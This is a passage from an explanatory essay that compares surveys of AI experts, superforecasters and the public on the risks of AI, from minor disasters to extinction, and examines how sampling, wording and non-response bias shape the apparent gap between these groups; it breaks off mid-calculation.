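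Those figures also suggest that LEAP's public sample may not be typical. When Pew asked a very similar question in 2024, 56% of its experts answered positively, almost the same as LEAP's 57.5%, but only 17% of its public did, compared with 42% of LEAP's. Either the public became much more positive about AI in less than two years, or LEAP's public participants like AI more than most adults do. If they do, their 35% may be too low, because people who see more benefit in AI tend to see less risk in it. A more typical sample might give a higher probability and narrow the 27-point gap, although it would have to be quite different to close it.

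### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI catastrophe, meaning one that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. With today's population, that would be more than 800 million deaths. Forecasters gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

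| If AI progress is … | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' probability of catastrophe is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. But they expected rapid progress to raise the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 by only about half, from $46 billion to $70 billion. So they expect faster progress to increase some harms much more than others. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is riskier because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

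Some experts expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a low probability of catastrophe depends partly on governments acting. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

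The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, such as a pandemic or nuclear war. In the rapid scenario, their median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. Calculated separately for each expert, AI's share of the total risk had a median of 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

These numbers are high for such an extreme event, but they do not show that experts are more worried about it than the public is, because the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the wave gives medians for the catastrophe only for the experts. LEAP therefore shows a reversal only for the smaller event, the one with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

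The public's missing estimate for a catastrophe could be higher or lower than the experts'. In the rapid scenario, experts gave a catastrophe by 2050 a probability of 5%, about a twelfth of the 62% they gave the smaller event. (This comparison is rough because the 62% covers all scenarios.) The public would reach the same 5% if it gave a catastrophe a seventh of the probability it gave the smaller event. It would only have to think that a serious AI failure is somewhat more likely to become a catastrophe than experts think it is. Lay people in the 1979 study judged nuclear power in much this way, estimating few deaths in an ordinary year and enormous numbers in a disastrous one. The public could therefore give a small AI disaster a lower probability than experts do and a huge one a higher probability.

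Expectations about the speed of progress work in the other direction. Suppose everyone accepted the experts' figures for the risk by 2100, 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and ignored anything in between. Someone who thought rapid progress had a 50% chance would put the overall risk at 6%, while someone who thought it had a 10% chance would put it at 2.8%. Two people could agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be, yet one would see about twice the risk because they expect it sooner.

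### AI researchers on extinction

The best-known expert estimates of extinction risk from AI come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

According to Portfolio, the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five major AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 10% (2,052 people) replied. After removing people they had invited by mistake, the researchers analysed the remaining 1,580 responses.

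Respondents to the main question estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The 1,489 combined answers to three versions of the question had a mean of 18.2%. Of those respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

A few very worried people could account for the mean but not for the median, because half of these researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

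It is less clear what the 10% refers to. The main question has no end date, so a researcher who thinks humans will lose control of their future in 2200 should include that in their estimate. Disempowerment can also happen without anyone dying, for example if AI systems permanently take over every important decision. LEAP's definition of catastrophe excludes that outcome but includes a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to recover, which might not count as extinction or disempowerment. The two surveys' figures are fairly close (10% here and between 2% and 10% by 2100 in LEAP), but they concern different events.

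Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI on balance and still take the risk of catastrophe seriously. In the 2023 survey round, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Most of this group would have counted as positive on Pew's question about AI's overall effect.

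In the 2024 round, researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. More chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for false information (83%) and large-scale manipulation of public opinion (77%) than for powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). When asked about pace, 34% were most optimistic about faster global progress over the next five years, 29% about the current speed and 34% about slower progress, so a 10% chance of extinction evidently does not lead most researchers to want a slowdown.

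Nine in ten of the people invited to the survey did not answer, so non-response bias could be large. The researchers thought that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the email addresses. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 round framed the extinction question. Grace argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated the survey because they misunderstood its method.

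Grace and colleagues also cautioned that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape what happens. The risk depends on how governments respond to accidents as well as on the technology, and AI researchers do not necessarily know how governments will respond. Skilled forecasters' answers to the same question are therefore useful.

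### AI experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants forecast the risks from nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, and answered dozens of related questions about nearer events. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) Results* gives the number of participants as 169. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, said they distinguished extinction from catastrophe, which they defined much as LEAP later did. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

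The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants also had incentives to persuade each other, and they exchanged millions of words over months of trying to do so.

The table gives the median probabilities from 30 AI experts (29 for extinction) and 88 superforecasters:

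| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

AI experts rated extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The gap was much larger over short periods, with a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. It was smallest for catastrophe by 2100, which experts rated nearly six times as likely.

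These results support the claim that AI experts are unusually worried, but superforecasters do not represent the public. Unlike a typical adult, they are practised at giving low probabilities to things that have never happened. They also do not always give lower probabilities than experts. In the 2022 XPT they gave far lower probabilities than AI experts to a catastrophe, but in LEAP's ninth wave they gave a higher probability than experts to a smaller harm.

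LEAP's experts gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, close to the XPT superforecasters' 0.73% and 2.13%. If progress is rapid, they gave 5% and 10%, close to the XPT experts' 5% and 12%. This similarity would make sense if the two XPT groups mostly disagreed about how fast AI would advance, but it may be a coincidence, because different people answered the two surveys in different years.

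### Why months of debate did not settle it

The XPT groups did not converge partly because they started from different, considered positions. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to Scientific American, that movement has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human existence. People who have spent years on these arguments are unlikely to hear a decisive new one in a tournament, and superforecasters who have learned to distrust dramatic predictions may not change their minds just because an expert finds one persuasive.

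The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100.

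Neither side changed its view much. Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Their estimates were closer for a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. Much of their dispute therefore seems to concern how soon AI could cause severe harm, and neither side could name an event before 2030 that would prove the other wrong.

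The size of the gap also makes it hard to close. Under Bayes' rule, a sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't before moving to 20%. A worrying test result is unlikely to be that strong, because a sceptic can say that laboratories would find and fix such behaviour, while a concerned expert can say that it shows what uncontrolled systems will do. Arguments alone are rarely that strong either, so it is not very surprising that months of them failed to close the gap.

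This suggests that experts' higher estimates do not come simply from knowing facts that superforecasters haven't heard, since the experts had months to share them. It does not show which group is right.

### What the public says about extinction

Researchers would need to ask experts and the public the same question to show that experts are more worried about extinction. AI Impacts surveyed only researchers, and the main XPT comparison is between experts and superforecasters. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the researchers changed the wording, so it isn't enough to compare just any public estimate with the experts'.

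One result seems to contradict this view. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported that a lay audience at Harvard gave a median answer of 40–60% to an adapted form of the AI Impacts question, compared with AI researchers' median of 5% in 2023. But people who go to an event about existential risk from AI are not typical of the public. The audience also chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly.

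Polls with better samples tend to describe risk in words that don't convert into probabilities. Kommersant reported that in a Politico poll of 2,100 US adults in September 2026, 63% saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity. That included 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Someone who chose "moderate" might have meant 1% or 30%. If the 17% meant what they said, even small probabilities from the other respondents would make the public's mean at least as high as the AI researchers' 18.3%, but the public's median could still be well below the researchers' 10%.

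Only Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey directly compares experts' and the public's percentage estimates of extinction risk. Voters gave higher probabilities than experts did, but few experts answered, so this is only weak evidence against the view that experts rate extinction as more likely. The well-matched evidence that experts see more danger than the public is therefore limited to AI accidents and attacks that kill dozens of people or cost $100 billion. Many AI experts give a probability of several percent or more for extinction, and for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but these estimates may be higher or lower than the public's.

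## The view that the two groups largely agree about AI's risks

Some researchers think experts and the public are about equally worried about AI. On this view, people get a distorted idea of what experts think because company leaders and a few famous scientists dominate the public debate. The main evidence is a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The three harms the surveyed researchers most often picked from a list were the same three the British public had picked most often. When asked for the one thing that most worried them, only about 3% of the researchers named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe.

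### Who answered the UCL survey

The team collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted between January 2020 and February 2024 to a website where researchers share work before peer review. The papers had 165,226 authors, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In June and July 2024, the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these authors.

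Of those, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The UCL team reported a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started. Its analysis uses 4,260 completed responses from people who ticked a consent box, or 4.3% of those invited. In its FAQ, AI Impacts used the lower rate and criticised the UCL team for not reporting any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. The UCL team didn't pay respondents, whereas AI Impacts paid its respondents about $50 each, so people with strong opinions may make up more of the UCL sample. O'Donovan and colleagues accepted that some self-selection was likely.

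About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, 81% were men and 71% had a PhD. The survey was only in English, though 17% of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries. They are more like ordinary researchers than Pew's conference speakers or LEAP's policy specialists are, but few of them can have worked at the handful of companies that build the most capable models.

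The team reused questions from existing British polls rather than surveying the public itself. Its main source was ONS (2023), a survey of adults in Great Britain that the UK's Office for National Statistics ran between July and October 2023. The researchers answered about a year after the public and came from all over the world. The team found no substantial differences between the answers of researchers based in the UK and those of the rest.

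### Similar harms, different benefits

The researchers' percentages below come from the UCL paper and from Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), a news report on the survey's first results.

| Answer | AI researchers (2024) | British public (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: misinformation and fake news | 77% | 68% |
| Harm: use of personal data without consent | 65% | 72% |
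| Harm: more cybercrime | 59% | 60% |
| Benefit: better access to education | 75% | 25% |
| Benefit: better access to healthcare | 57% | 31% |
| AI could have no positive impact | under 1% | 36% |
| AI has more benefits than risks | 54% | 14% |
| Benefits and risks are about equal | 33% | 43% |
| AI has more risks than benefits | 9% | 28% |

Experts and the public rank the harms slightly differently, but the shares differ by at most nine points, and by one point for cybercrime. The gaps on benefits range from 26 to 50 points. Pew's survey, conducted in a different country, also found the two groups nearly level on inaccurate information.

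Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, found something similar in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists. The study sorted scientists and the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. Among scientists, 40.9% were "ambivalent", seeing a lot of both, and 9.5% were "sceptical", compared with 21.2% and 25.3% of the public. If "sceptical" means seeing high risks and low benefits, as the label suggests, 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. Adding the ambivalent people to the "positive" ones (20.6% of scientists and 4.4% of the public) suggests that 62% of scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits. So the two groups may differ very little in how many people see high risks, but a great deal in how many see high benefits.

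The groups also held similar views on some policy questions. Among the researchers, 47% of academics and 43% of industry staff thought that companies should need explicit permission from creators to train AI on their text or images, compared with 37% of the UK public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", while 5% of the researchers did. Among those who gave an opinion, about 49% of both academics and the public thought permission should be required. Loakman and Lin found a much wider gap on nearly the same issue, but in a small convenience sample.

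The comparison with ONS is flawed in both halves of the table because ONS asked people how AI could affect "your life", while the UCL team asked researchers how it could affect "people's lives". Some retired respondents told ONS that AI was of little use to them. A retired teacher who thinks AI will help pupils could truthfully say it won't benefit her own life, while a researcher who thinks the same would tick "education". This must widen the gap on benefits.

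The same difference in wording may hide a gap in how the two groups see AI's harms. The researchers were asked about people in general, and the public about themselves. It is easier to believe that AI will expose somebody to cybercrime than that it will expose you, so the researchers would be expected to tick cybercrime more often, but they ticked it no more often than the public did. If both groups had been asked about their own lives, the public might well have appeared more worried than the researchers.

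Education probably explains part of the gap in expected benefits too. In the ONS survey, 20% of people with a degree thought that AI could do nothing positive for them, compared with 43% of those without one. Comparing the researchers with graduates instead of all adults would remove nearly half of the 35-point gap on that question. ONS found few such differences between social groups in their views on harms, so the agreement on harms is less likely to be due to who took part.

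The match between experts and the public on harms in 2023 and 2024 may not have lasted. All of these figures are at least two years old, and the UCL team ran its survey before the release of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When Jack Stilgoe, a member of the UCL team, announced a 2026 survey of the UK public with King's College London, he said that people were becoming more concerned about AI.

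### How the team arrived at 3%

A total of 3,718 researchers answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried topic-modelling software, which groups texts automatically, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer to up to three categories.

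The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people. Researchers more often named the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%) or hype (5.1%).

With so many categories, each was bound to look small. Some answers fell into more than one category, so the percentages add up to about 137%, and an even spread would have put about 2.7% in each. Existential risk's share is slightly higher.

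The total also depends on how the coders divided answers into categories. The UCL team combined four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one. It did not combine the five categories of fears about advanced AI: existential risk, alignment and control (whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control, 4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). These five add up to 12%, or perhaps 11% after allowing for answers in two categories. About as many answers named malicious use, the most common worry on the list.

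The 11% figure also doesn't measure the share of researchers who fear a catastrophe. One respondent in the "advanced AI" category said only that artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people at most tasks) was the most interesting topic. Someone whose greatest fear is a terrorist using AI to design a virus, meanwhile, would probably be counted under "malicious use". Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, wrote that few of those who mentioned misuse described a specific case. She did most of the coding herself, and she thought the 3% figure was incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. She still concluded that such fears were a small part of researchers' concerns, and most researchers did name something else, however the categories are grouped.

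### AI as a "normal" technology

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that AI and the people who research it are more "normal" than the public debate suggests. The word comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who want people to think of AI as they do other powerful technologies, not as a potential superintelligence. The UCL team's evidence is that researchers mostly worry about what people will do with AI once it leaves the laboratory. The team recommended that policymakers and researchers spend less effort on speculating about future risks and more on the harms that already concern the public.

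The survey supports the claim about researchers fairly well. They worry about misuse, careless users, profit-seeking companies and an unfair distribution of the gains, much as a chemist might worry about pesticides or an engineer about cars. Only 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

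But 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. It is odd to believe this about a normal technology, though the survey had no definition of AGI and no question about when it would arrive, so someone expecting it in 2150 could agree.

The claim about AI itself doesn't follow from the survey. Whether AI will spread slowly and stay under control, as earlier technologies mostly have, depends on the systems and the institutions around them, and researchers' worries are at best indirect evidence about that. The policy recommendation doesn't follow either, because a hazard that few people put first may still be likely and bad enough to deserve a great deal of work.

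### Naming a worry and estimating a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues presented the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's emphasis on existential risk. The result is compatible with the latest AI Impacts survey, from 2024, although the two can seem to conflict because the median researcher in that survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10%.

Suppose 100 researchers all put human extinction from AI at 10% and all regard a flood of misinformation as certain. Each could reasonably name misinformation as the main worry, since it is already happening, and then nobody would name extinction. Now suppose that in another group of 100, three put extinction at 50% and name it as their main worry, while the rest put it at zero and name something else. Judging by answers to the open question, the second group would look more worried about extinction, since 3% name it and nobody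 in the first group does. Yet the second group's average probability of extinction is 1.5%, compared with 10% for the first.

The UCL survey contains a real example of the same effect. In it, 77% of the researchers ticked misinformation on a list of harms, but it was the greatest worry in only 8.8% of the written answers. The lower figure does not mean that the other researchers are unconcerned about misinformation.

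The 2024 AI Impacts survey is the best test of this view because it asked the same researchers about their concerns and about the chance of extinction. More of them were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%), and Portfolio reported 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe. Everyday harms also came first in the UCL survey, but 43% is far above the 3% reported there. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers also put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Researchers can therefore rank misinformation well above an AI catastrophe and still think there is a substantial chance of catastrophe.

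Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepted part of the UCL team's point. She wrote in the FAQ that researchers commonly seem more concerned about problems other than extinction, and that it is unclear how much of the probability they gave refers to extinction rather than a lasting loss of human power.

O'Donovan and colleagues also objected to asking for probabilities at all, because they thought it implied that researchers have special knowledge of the future and hid how uncertain they are. A result from the 2023 AI Impacts survey gives this objection some support. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Someone who has barely considered the question may answer 5% without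 holding a settled belief. The open question avoids this problem because researchers have to think of extinction unprompted.

Grace replies that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that rough guesses from informed people are better than unstated ones. She is right that a question about worries can't replace a question about probabilities. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs some idea of how likely it is, and it can't get that from knowing that most people mentioned other worries.

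### Agreement on order and agreement on level

AI researchers and the public, choosing from one list, ranked the same three harms highest. This sets AI apart from nuclear power, which the experts in *Rating the Risks* ranked far lower for risk than the lay groups did. Researchers and the public seem to notice the same problems with AI, whatever else they disagree about. Researchers may not realise this, since *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reported that they tended towards a "deficit model" of the public, which attributes disagreement to ignorance.

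However, two groups can rank risks in the same order and still disagree about how high they are. If a member of the public rates misinformation at 9 out of 100, job losses at 6 and extinction at 3, and an expert rates them at 90, 60 and 30, their rankings match, but the expert gives each risk ten times the rating. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, voters and AI experts ranked the risks similarly, but voters rated them higher.

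The percentages for the three shared harms are some evidence about each group's level of concern, because they count how many people have a given worry, but they don't measure how strong the worry is. For example, a researcher who expects a few more convincing scam emails and a pensioner who expects to lose her savings would give the same survey answer.

The UCL survey can't be used to compare experts' and the public's views on catastrophe, because nobody asked the public its open question. The share of British adults naming existential risk might also have been 3%, or it might have been 1% or 15%. Even if the shares matched, the two groups could assign very different probabilities to extinction. One person who ranks it sixteenth among AI's dangers may put its probability at one in a million, and another at one in ten.

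## How the choice of respondents changes the gap

Surveys disagree about who sees more risk in AI partly because they count different people as "experts" and as "the public". The choice of samples can make either group look more worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The lay survey that accompanied the XPT found a median of 5% for extinction under one wording of the question, a fifth of the AI safety leaders' figure. But the audience at the Harvard book event gave a median answer of around 50%, about five times the 10% median among AI researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey.

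Neither comparison is sound, because both the questions and the respondents differ. Still, all four figures come from real surveys of people described as experts or members of the public.

### Entry rules

Each survey has an entry rule, the test a person must meet before the organisers will count their answer.

| Sample | Who could take part | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Published authors, AI Impacts, 2023 | People who published in 2022 at one of five AI conferences or in one journal | 2,778 |
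| Published authors, UCL, 2024 | People who had posted a paper on AI, including scientists who use AI in other fields | 4,260 |
| US conference speakers, Pew, 2024 | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who live in the US and work on AI | 1,013 |
| Invited forecasters, LEAP, 2025 | Experts from industry, academia and policy who joined a monthly panel | 339 |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | People who attended a summit on existential risk and let the organisers share their answers | 59 |
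| Public, online panel, 2024 | US registered voters on a recruitment platform | 396 |
| Public, address-based panel, 2024 | US adults whose home address Pew had drawn at random | 5,410 |
| Public, event audience, 2026 | People who came to a talk about extinction from AI and answered before and after it | 89 |

The UCL and AI Impacts rules both select published authors, but the UCL rule could include a biologist who once used AI to sort images of cells, and the AI Impacts rule usually would not. Neither LEAP's rule nor the rule for safety leaders requires technical skill.

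Researchers recognised early that survey results depend on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, polled several groups in 2012 and 2013 and kept their answers separate. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and Müller and Bostrom described its members as mostly theory-minded and often critical of claims that progress would be easy. Another had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. A third belonged to a Greek professional association that accepts only published AI researchers. A single average over these groups would have depended mostly on how many people from each replied.

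The XPT gives the cleanest measure of how much the choice of expert matters, because all its participants answered the same question in the same months. Grace and colleagues list each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100: 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risk, 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general, and 0.38% for superforecasters. The existential-risk group had only 15 members, and its median is more than twelve times the superforecasters'. The AI experts' median is hardly distinguishable from that of the nuclear and biological specialists, whose work doesn't require much knowledge of AI, since the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10%. This similarity suggests that working on catastrophic risk, or spending time among people who do, raised the estimates more than knowledge of AI did,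 though the samples are too small to establish this.

Changing the expert group can also remove a gap. Tech Brew reported that 25% of the UCL survey's industry respondents thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while the academics agreed with the public. A survey of industry staff alone would therefore have found that experts are more permissive than the public.

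### Safety leaders

The February 2026 figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of risks to humanity's survival. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The mean was 34%, nine points above the median, because nine of the 59 put the probability at 70% or more.

This sample had passed through at least three filters. The organisers chose whom to invite, the invitees chose whether to come, and the published data covers only attendees who agreed to share their answers. Career choice had narrowed the pool before anyone was invited. People who think AI poses little danger have little reason to make a career of preventing harm from it, and people who worry mainly about discrimination by present-day systems would probably join a different field with its own meetings.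 The organisers wrote that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserve attention. One critic of the survey guessed that the invitees represent perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

A selected group can still be right, since people may have entered the field because the arguments for danger are good. But the 25% figure then reflects the judgment of people whom those arguments persuaded, and it doesn't show that experts in general find them persuasive.

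The answers also varied widely, from 5% to 95%, and a quarter of the respondents gave 14% or less. Several distinguished sharply between the two outcomes in the question, including one who put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. So even a sample chosen for its concern about AI includes people whose estimates would be ordinary in the AI Impacts data.

### An audience at a book talk

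The Harvard survey shows the same effect among lay people. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. He and the moderator, Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin, asked the audience the same questions before and after the event and described the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

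About 180 people came to the Harvard event, and 89 completed both questionnaires. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before Soares spoke and 56.9% after the event. The safety leaders' mean a month earlier was 34%, so even before he spoke, this lay audience was more worried than people who work on the problem professionally. The comparison is rough, partly because the Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which must push estimates up.

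The 50.5% most likely reflects who came, since neither the talk nor prior knowledge can explain it. Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little. An evening about a book with that title attracts people who already find its claim plausible or alarming. It also attracts people who know the subject, and 42 of the 89 said they had met the arguments "a great deal" or at "expert level", so the group doesn't represent the public well.

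Kestin and Soares asked whether people agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed in 2023. Other pollsters had already used the same sentence, so comparing the results shows how much the choice of respondents matters when the wording stays the same.

| Lay sample | Agreed |
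|---|---|
| Harvard book-event audience before the talk, 2026 | 93% |
| US voters, 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | about 40% |

The highest and lowest of these figures are 53 points apart, and both come from people with some link to the same university. Opinion may have shifted between 2023 and 2026, which could account for part of the spread. But the undergraduates were less concerned than the voters had been a year earlier, which a steady rise in worry would not produce. Depending on the sample, a comparison with experts on this sentence could show the public as nearly unanimous or mostly unconvinced.

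### Who answers the invitation

The entry rule determines which people a survey is about. Non-response bias is a separate problem that can arise even when the rule is good. Even if all 59 safety leaders had come from a perfect list and everyone on it had replied, the survey would have covered only safety leaders. By contrast, the AI Impacts surveys had a reasonable list but few replies.

In 2023 Grace and her team gathered 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. In 2024 the rate was about 10%. Grace and colleagues call the 2023 rate typical for this type of survey. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for invitation lists above 20,000. This is a fair defence of the team's diligence, but a sample with a typical response rate can still be biased. In an online debate about the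 2023 results, one critic pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates of 60% or more.

A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and critics argue that this happened here. The clearest example is Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who received the 2023 invitation, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist, and Dietterich noted that not every AI researcher accepts this. If many sceptical researchers also declined, the answers would come disproportionately from people who find such questions reasonable, and those people probably see more risk.

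Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had two other complaints. The list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email to ask for more work, and she suspected that the survey therefore attracted junior people, who get less email, and people keen to be heard. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also objected to the extinction questions, but he took part and regretted it only later, so the data include at least one sceptic who disliked the questions.

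### Grace's reply

Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should cover whether AI researchers consider extinction a concern, even if others study different harms. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she responds to the charge of bias mainly by arguing that most researchers did not know the survey covered extinction, so they could not have avoided the topic on purpose. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress". It linked to earlier surveys, but extinction was not prominent on either linked page.

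The team also paid people to take part. It first offered $50 to one small random group and nothing to another, saw a substantially higher response in the paid group, and then offered the money to everyone.

Other checks looked for signs of bias in the data:

- **Dropping out.** About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Grace worked out a worst case in which the missing 5% were exactly the least worried people, and another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question. The median would still have been 5%.
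- **Safety researchers.** Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. The 5% median among people who had given the subject little thought points the same way.
- **Recognition of the organisers.** In 2022 the team varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, and the response rates did not change in any systematic way.
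- **Demographics.** Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

These checks make it very unlikely that committed safety campaigners produced the 5% median, but Grace did not claim that they rule out all bias. She accepted that safety researchers are probably more likely to answer, and she knew of a few people who had not taken part because of their opinions. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve of the tens of thousands invited used it, and two of them cited the consequences they expected from such research as one of their reasons. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how common that motive is, and they leave out the sceptics who matter most to the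 criticism, those who did not respond at all.

The 2023 figures give a partial test of how much people who opted out, as Dietterich did, could have changed the result. That year, 3,270 people opened the questionnaire, and 492 of them left without answering anything. Around 40% of those who did answer, or about 1,111 people, put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If all 492 had left because they thought the risk negligible, the share among everyone who opened it would be 1,111 ÷ 3,270, or 34%, so their leaving can't have changed the result much. The calculation leaves out anyone who remembered an earlier round and deleted the email, as a researcher who, like Dietterich, knew what the questions had been "in previous years" may well have done.

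### How much bias would it take?

In the online debate, one defender of the survey asked what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. Call a researcher "worried" if they give at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and let *p* be the true share of worried researchers among everyone on the list. Worried people reply at three times the rate of the others, so the share of worried people among the replies is

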